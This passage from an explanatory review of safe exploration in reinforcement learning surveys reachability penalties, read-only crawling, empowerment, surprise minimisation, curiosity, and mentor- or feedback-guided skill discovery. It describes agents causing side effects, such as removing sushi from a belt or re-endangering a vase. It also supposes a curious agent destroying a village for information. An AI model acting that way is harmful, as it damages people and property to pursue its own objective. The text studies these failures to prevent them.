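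Because the network learns from experience, an agent can't discover that vases stay broken until its data include a broken vase. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that training on recorded data first could make an agent safe from its first step, but those recordings would have to include accidents someone else had already had. Habits can also mislead the network. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, that trip will look irreversible. And if the observations include a clock showing the date, no observation ever recurs, so every action looks irreversible.

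### Counting the options an action removes

A rule that only asks whether the agent can get back treats all irreversible actions alike. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can never return to the original state, so it has nothing more to lose by breaking the rest. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, solve this by measuring how many states the agent puts out of reach. Their penalty is the average, over all states, of

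max(reachability if the agent had done nothing − reachability now, 0).

Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room with one vase. There are 20 states, ten with the vase intact and ten with it broken. Once the vase is broken, the robot can never reach the first ten, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

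The comparison with doing nothing matters because the world changes by itself. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting state instead, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible.

Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted caused a different problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Some versions of the agent then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Their measure then worked in all three of their main test worlds, including the one where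 the agent can push a box into a corner.

The experiments used small grids, and the agents had access to a simulator that computed what would happen if they did nothing. The agents began by acting at random and did so gradually less often over the first 9,000 of 10,000 episodes. The results therefore show that the penalty improved the final policy, but they don't show that it made exploration safe.

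Doing nothing can be a poor standard of comparison too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Allowing only actions that read

On the web, designers can tell a program to read and never write. Every request to a website carries a method, such as GET to fetch a page or DELETE to remove one. RFC 9110, the standard that defines them, classifies four methods, including GET, as "safe" because they are "essentially read-only". This classification exists so that crawlers can work "without fear of causing harm".

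A crawler that sends only safe requests, such as GET, doesn't have to judge what any link does. The website's owner is responsible for making sure that a GET request deletes nothing, even if the address ends in something like "page?do=delete". A commenter on The Daily WTF pointed out that the government site erased by Google's crawler had broken this rule.

Many other sites also broke it. The older version of the standard said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything but retrieve. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that this phrase officially allows exceptions. Many developers had probably never considered the question. In a debate on a web standards mailing list, Allen (2002) argued that a developer who chose GET for a form had no idea what the method implied. The blogger Ian Bicking wrote that unsafe links were as old as the web, and that expecting people to fix old sites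 that nobody maintained was unrealistic.

The consequences became obvious in 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links before the user clicked on them. Willison reported that it did this inside password-protected applications and bypassed the pop-ups that ask users to confirm a deletion. According to eWeek, the software company 37Signals began blocking the program after finding that it triggered functions such as account deletion, and a few customers complained that their accounts had disappeared.

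Full compliance wouldn't prevent all harm either. Under RFC 9110, a request can still count as safe if it adds to a log that fills the server's storage and crashes it, or if it charges an advertiser for a click. The definition covers what the program asked for and who is to blame, not what the request causes. The network scans described earlier were also meant to gather information, but they stopped machines.

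Crawlers no longer only read pages. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* reports that Google's crawlers also send requests such as POST and DELETE, though DELETE and four other less common methods make up under 1.5% of the total. The crawlers send those five when they run page scripts that trigger them. Some of this is worth allowing, because a program that only reads can never find out what most buttons do.

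### Drives that oppose novelty

The rules so far limit an explorer whose reward still comes from coverage or curiosity. Another option is to change the reward so that the agent loses some of it when it gets into trouble.

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. It is an obvious candidate for such a constraint because it falls when the agent gets stuck. In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Rifel (2025) proposes penalising any move that leads to a state with low empowerment. He plans to test this on a pendulum and then on a robot arm with no-go zones. He expects fewer safety violations but has not yet published results.

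Krakovna and colleagues explain why tracking an agent's loss of empowerment can miss damage. Empowerment measures how many futures the agent can choose between, regardless of which futures they are. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi. The vase breaks but the sushi survives, so the agent may have as many options as before.

Empowerment also rewards having options rather than using them. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) found that empowerment-driven agents move to the state with the most options and tend to stay there. In a world with four rooms and limited energy, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. The agent in Mantiuk and colleagues' lava world never left its starting point.

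Surprise minimisation goes further and reverses the curiosity reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for being in states that resemble those it has already seen in the current episode. The reward is

ln p(current state),

where p comes from a model that the agent updates at every step. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to standing upright and 0.01 to lying on the floor, standing earns −0.1 and falling earns −4.6.

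With no task reward, these agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The comparison agents, which used random network distillation or the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues, learned to jump off a cliff and a pedestal, and to roll around on a treadmill, which gave them a greater variety of falls. This is clearer evidence than the dancing in Montezuma's Revenge that a novelty reward can attract an agent to harm, although the comparison used only three runs per method.

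Surprise minimisation works when the world keeps disturbing the agent. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce "degenerate solutions" in a static world, where little changes unless the agent acts. The simplest is standing still. Another may be lying at the bottom of a pit, where everything looks the same after the initial shock. The agent is also surprised only by what it observes, so it could keep surprise low by turning its camera to the wall.

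Berseth and colleagues combined the two drives by measuring novelty against everything the agent had ever seen, and surprise only within the current episode. On the treadmill, the combination produced a better walk than surprise minimisation alone. So an agent can try new ways of staying stable, but the novelty bonus brings back some of the original risk.

The maximum occupancy principle avoids the problem of staying put, because it rewards the agent for using its options. At each step the agent receives

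α × (entropy of its actions) + β × (entropy of what follows),

where α and β are weights. As in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the agent has a reason to avoid death because a dead agent earns nothing.

How well an agent that seeks variety avoids death depends on how much it values later rewards. Suppose it always has eight harmless actions and one fatal one, and only variety of action counts. The formulas of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues imply that it takes the fatal action about once in a billion steps if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and about once in 66 steps if each counts for half as much. The probability never reaches zero, because occasionally trying the fatal action adds a little variety.

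The principle can also favour risky places. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole on a track where the controls were unreliable in one half. An agent rewarded for varied outcomes spent more time in the unreliable half, and at some settings it survived for a considerably shorter time as a result.

In the most complex test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin without being given a task. But the designers had specified that an episode ended for good if the robot's torso touched the ground. If the episode had continued, a fallen robot could still have waved its legs in many ways, so it would have had less reason to stay upright. With this rule, the designers had in effect labelled falling as harmful.

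The principle takes other creatures into account only through the second weight, β. In another simulation, the agent could open or close a fence around a pet that moved at random. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent gained variety by operating it. With β at 1, the agent left it open almost all the time, because a free pet made the future more varied. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would have no reason to free a pet that stayed still.

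### Could curiosity protect people by itself?

Some people hope that a sufficiently curious AI would need no separate safety rule. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. The writer Scott Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies are usually harmed as a result.

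The argument needs at least four premises:

1. A curious agent preserves whatever it can still learn from.
2. It can learn more from people than from anything it could put in their place.
3. People remain a source of new information indefinitely.
4. The agent learns most by leaving people unharmed.

The first premise is plausible for an agent that seeks information and plans far ahead, because it has a reason not to destroy a library it hasn't read. But suppose that watching a village yields 1 bit of information a day, and an experiment that destroys the village yields 30 bits. If the agent values each day's information at 90% of the previous day's, watching forever is worth 10 bits, so it runs the experiment immediately. If it values all days equally and has 100 days left, it watches for 99 days and runs the experiment on the last.

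The second premise depends on how the agent measures interest. An agent rewarded for prediction error could get more reward from watching television static than from any conversation. Even with a better measure, Musk's comparison between a world with people and one without them is too narrow, because the agent would compare preserving people with everything else it could do with the same land, energy and materials.

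The third premise is somewhat plausible, since people keep producing new ideas, tools and art. But a novelty bonus shrinks as things become familiar, and an agent might get most of its novelty from a few people, or from recordings and simulations of them.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Researchers often learn how something works by disturbing it, and a person's reaction to fear or pain is information too. Curiosity might give an agent a reason to keep people in existence, but not to treat them well.

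### A frightened person, a private file and a broken egg

All these rules have difficulty with two kinds of case. The first is harm that leaves the agent's surroundings as they were. For example, a robot may frighten a person who is calm again an hour later, or an agent may read somebody's medical file and then close it. The second is an irreversible change that harms nobody, such as breaking an egg to cook it. The table assumes that the agent can observe the egg and the person's behaviour, and its last column gives the value judgement in each rule.

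| Rule | Frightened person | Private file | Broken egg | What the rule treats as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnability, reversibility and relative reachability | Allowed if the person calms down | Allowed | Blocked or penalised | Keeping the same states within reach |
| Read-only actions | Allowed if watching is enough to frighten them | Allowed | Blocked | Leaving things unchanged |
| Empowerment | Favoured if the person reacts predictably | Favoured if it opens up new options | Slightly discouraged | Having control |
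| Surprise minimisation | Discouraged until it becomes routine | Allowed if the file looks ordinary | Discouraged until it becomes routine | Familiarity |
| Maximum occupancy | Favoured if the reactions are varied | Allowed | Slightly discouraged | A varied future |
| Curiosity | Favoured while it is informative | Favoured while it is informative | Favoured while it is informative | Learning |

Combining the rules in the first two rows wouldn't protect the frightened person or the patient, because both rules allow those harms. The private file passes a test of reversibility because the file itself doesn't change, but nobody can make a person who has seen its contents forget them. A designer could include what people know in the state description, but the agent couldn't observe it directly.

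The measure of Krakovna and colleagues can also penalize useful actions. Breaking an egg can incur the same penalty as breaking a vase, because each puts half the states out of reach. They solve this for an agent whose task is to make an omelette, since the reward outweighs the penalty, but an explorer with no task has no such reward. A penalty large enough to protect the vase may prevent the explorer from ever learning to cook, while one small enough to allow cooking puts the vase at risk.

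To distinguish between losing access to one state and losing access to another, designers have to say which matters more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, learned from human feedback, so that the agent is penalized more for losing access to some states than to others.

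## Can people guide exploration before there is a task?

People can often recognise a danger that they couldn't have written into a cost function. Before there is a task, they can help by exploring for the agent, judging the agent's hypothetical behaviour, or reacting to what it does while it learns. Each approach has reduced harm in simulated tests. But several of the methods still begin with unguided exploration, and people can only warn about dangers they recognise.

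### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their theorem about agents that try everything. Mentee pursues reward according to its current beliefs and leaves all exploration to a mentor. It sometimes hands control to the mentor, who chooses the next action. The mentor could be a surgeon, a pilot, or a program that people already trust to be safe.

Mentee hands over more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. It starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and each policy the mentor might have. It then calculates V, the information it expects to gain if the mentor acts for the next m steps. For each m, the chance of handing over is

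min(1, ηV/m),

where η sets how readily the agent defers. The overall chance is a weighted average across all values of m. It includes calculations from recent steps, which gives the mentor a chance to finish a longer sequence of actions. The experiment used an η of 0.1. If Mentee expects 2 bits of information per step, it hands over with probability 0.2. If it expects only 0.05 bits, it hands over about once in 200 steps.

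Information gain drew Mantiuk and colleagues' agent to the ice. In Mentee, it determines when the agent calls the mentor, and the mentor decides where the agent goes.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the chance of handing over falls to zero because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee learns what following the mentor would earn, so it would change its plan if its own choices earned less. The proof assumes that the mentor's real policy is among those Mentee considers.

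In the grid of traps described earlier, Mentee handed control to its mentor on 6.7% of steps. It outperformed the mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor's, so if the mentor walks onto a rotten floorboard, Mentee will too. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward, because it might generalise badly from what it has seen. Like asymptotic optimality, their guarantee does not account for what Mentee has already lost by falling into a trap.

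Handing control to a mentor has an advantage over letting a person veto bad actions, because it can protect the agent from dangers that nobody has noticed. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never try some dangerous sequences of actions, simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed them.

Mentee needs a reward for the steps it takes alone. An explorer without a reward could still use the handover rule, but it would learn only about the places its mentor goes.

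### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must consult a mentor to avoid irreparable harm. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Because small risks build up over many steps, the agent has to bring its total risk close to the mentor's, which is much harder than keeping its average risk low.

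In the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the usual setting, where no mistake is permanent. Its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can then both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

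This result also assumes "local generalization", which means that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. Suppose the risk of an action can change by at most 2 percentage points per metre. Copying what the mentor did half a metre away then adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward and never get a reset. At each step, their agent does the following:

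1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that state is too different, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it acts on its prediction.

The agent also asks the mentor at random times to keep its predictions accurate. On average, it eventually earns almost as much reward per step as the mentor. This comparison closes the loophole in Mentee's guarantee because it starts both of them from the same place, so an agent that falls into a pit the mentor would have avoided is penalized for all the reward it misses afterwards.

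The agent may need a lot of help, though. If n numbers describe a state and the agent runs for T steps, it asks for help at random on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of those steps. Over a million steps, this is 10% when n is 2 and 53% when n is 10, not counting any questions about unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

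An agent rewarded for novelty would presumably have to ask people questions even more often, because the less familiar a state is, the larger its novelty bonus and the more likely the agent is to ask about it.

### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can also label a danger before the agent meets it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses the model to generate sequences of behaviour. A person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict these labels. An agent then plans with the predicted labels as its reward.

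The method generates four kinds of sequence: those the networks score differently from one another, those they score highest, those they score lowest, and those least like earlier examples. The highest-scoring sequences can expose behaviour that the networks wrongly score as good. The lowest-scoring ones provide examples of danger, which are otherwise rare. In a car-racing game, leaving out the lowest-scoring sequences worsened the results most.

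The clearest safety test used a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison methods used labels only from places the agent had visited during training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. It also corrected the networks' mistaken early prediction that the area beyond the goal was good.

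The test made this unusually easy. A program that knew the right labels took the place of the person, and the researchers wrote the model of movement by hand. Each imagined sequence was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. Reddy and colleagues describe the layout as a sanity check, and say the method should not succeed there if the imagined moves have to be physically possible. The result shows that an agent can learn about a danger from labels alone, but not whether a learned model would imagine the right dangers.

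ReQueST can also move the harm to an earlier stage, because when the researchers don't write the model by hand, they train it on data from random exploration, which may enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the harm per task may be small. That argument is reasonable for minor damage such as scratches and dents, but not for a fatal accident. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations or records of past failures. Safe demonstrations would avoid new accidents, but a model trained on data without falls may not depict one accurately enough for a person to label it.

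### Showing the agent what to do and what to avoid

Skill-discovery methods can learn harmful behaviour when nobody guides them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Do's and Don'ts* that such methods may learn to trip, roll, or enter hazardous areas. In their tests, an unguided method called METRA mostly taught a simulated four-legged robot to move by rolling. When half of the map was hazardous, METRA still tried to cover both halves.

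Their alternative, DoDont, normally uses eight short videos, four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour. Before exploration starts, a network learns to tell which kind of video a movement came from. During exploration, the agent's reward is

network's score × METRA's reward.

If the network gives a running step 0.9 and a roll 0.05, the roll earns as much as the step only if METRA's reward for the roll is 18 times its reward for the step.

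Simulated robots learned to run without rolling or flipping from videos of running, labeled desirable, and videos of rolling or flipping, labeled undesirable. One video of each kind was enough for the four-legged robot to learn to run, and it ran in several directions even though the running video showed only one. Without the undesirable examples, performance dropped at first and the robot took a long time to learn.

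In the map with a hazardous half, DoDont used videos of movement towards the safe side as its good examples. The agent covered much of the safe half and avoided the other. However, a hand-written reward for being on the safe side did even better, because that rule was easy to write. The videos were more useful for ruling out flips, because a hand-written penalty sometimes punished ordinary running by mistake, which stopped one of the robots from learning to run properly.

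A low score removes most of the reward for a bad movement but doesn't add a penalty, so the agent might still cross a hazard to reach well-rewarded ground beyond it. DoDont also needs videos from the same environment, which means somebody may have to record a robot falling to teach it to avoid falls. Kim and colleagues suggest that video-generation models could eventually produce these videos instead.

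### Choosing between clips

People can also respond to behaviour as it emerges. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, show a person two short clips of the agent and ask which is better. A network learns a score that explains these choices, so that a clip scoring one point more than another should win about 73% of the time. The agent's reward is then

α × preference score + skill-discovery reward,

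where a higher α gives more weight to people's preferences. The main experiments set α to 0.2.

The researchers tested this in a round room with four hazardous areas, using a program to simulate the person's choices. An unguided method, LSD, covered the room without regard to the hazards. They then gave each set of skills to a controller that had to reach random goals, without telling it where the hazards were:

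| How the agent learned its skills | Goals reached | Average cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided (LSD) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Combining the two rewards reduced measured unsafe behavior by 44%, while the share of goals the agent reached fell by only 1 percentage point. Putting preferences first was safer, but the agent learned too few skills to reach many of the goals.

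For the first 30,000 of a million training steps, the agent explored without any preference feedback, because a person could have learned little from its early behaviour. In the more complex robot simulations, this stage lasted 150,000 steps. With only 40 comparisons to learn from, the guided agent avoided hazards no better than the unguided one.

Hussonnois and colleagues report that a negative α can produce skills "contrary to human value". They present no data on this, but the formula makes it plausible. Suppose staying on safe ground has a preference score of 3 and entering a hazard has a score of −2. With α at 0.2, these add 0.6 and −0.4 to the reward. With α at −0.2, they add −0.6 and 0.4, so the agent gets more reward for entering the hazard. The more accurately people describe what they want to avoid, the more precisely the reversed reward directs the agent towards it. The researchers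 recommend keeping α positive, but anyone who can edit the training code can make it negative.

### Naming what the agent does

Comparing clips becomes inefficient when people want many kinds of behaviour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask a person to name what each clip shows, such as running or jumping, or to mark it "irrelevant". The agent then receives extra reward for behaviour that fits the named categories.

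Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are split evenly among four wanted categories. A label is then informative about a wanted category half the time. According to the paper's formula, a comparison aimed at one chosen category is informative only about 11% of the time. With 16 categories, labels are still informative half the time, but comparisons are informative only 3% of the time.

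The paper does not measure harm, and "irrelevant" is a poor substitute for "dangerous" because the label could cover both lying still and crashing into a wall. To save people's time, the method also stops showing them clips that its network already classes as irrelevant, so a new and dangerous behaviour could be classed that way without anyone seeing it.

The choice of categories is also a value judgement. This method treated backflips as one of the desired skills for a simulated robot called Cheetah. Kim and colleagues used flips by the same kind of robot as an example of what to avoid, because flipping could damage a real machine.

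### Effort, unforeseen dangers and lost variety

The methods ask for different kinds of help at different times:

| Method | What people provide | When | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Actions | When the agent expects to learn from them | 6.7% of steps in the grid test |
| Asking for help | Actions | In unfamiliar states and at random | At least 10% of a million steps, if two numbers describe a state |
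| ReQueST | Labels for imagined steps | After training the world model, before the agent acts | Only simulated people tested |
| DoDont | Videos | Before exploration | Eight videos |
| Preferences | Choices between clips | During exploration, after an unguided start | 1,400 choices in an hour |
| Category labels | Names for clips | During exploration, after an unguided start | 400 labels in about 20 minutes |

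Videos probably take the least effort if somebody already has them. Each preference or category label took about three seconds, but the researchers gave the labels themselves and knew the task. They also judged still pictures of the agent's path across a map, which is much quicker than watching a robot use its arms. A mentor has to be available throughout and know how to perform the actions, whereas a person comparing clips only has to recognise which is better.

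Language models could reduce this effort. Hussonnois and colleagues (2026) cite *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) as an example of guiding an agent with prompts. They argue that methods relying on such prior knowledge can't adapt to unforeseen situations, but they didn't test one or report how much harm it caused. A fair safety test would have to count harmful events as well as useful skills, since a language model could recognise a useful skill and still miss what the robot knocked over while performing it.

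Methods that take all their guidance at the start have the most trouble with unforeseen dangers. A robot that has seen videos of rolling has no particular reason to avoid pulling a lamp off a table. Preferences and category labels let people object to something they hadn't anticipated, but only after the agent has done it. People also have to see the harm, and a picture of the robot's path wouldn't show that it had frightened somebody.

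ReQueST could reveal an unexpected danger in advance if its model can depict that danger. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states can do so without anyone predicting the danger, but only if it notices that something has changed. For example, it won't ask for help on a wet floor that looks almost the same as a dry one.

Guidance can also narrow what the agent learns, although a good preference can make its skills more useful. In one test, simulated preferences for moving a box led every robot to push it to more places than the unguided method did. Category labels are more restrictive, because the agent earns extra reward only for behaviour that somebody has named. Real people using the interface could add categories during training, but only up to a fixed number.

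These methods often give the agent part of a task along with the safety advice. DoDont's good examples showed running, and the researchers then measured how well the robots ran. In the locomotion tests of category labels, the wanted categories were the same tasks the researchers later used to evaluate the agent. These results are good evidence that people can steer an agent towards behaviour they already want, but weaker evidence about agents meant to discover useful behaviour that nobody has thought to request.
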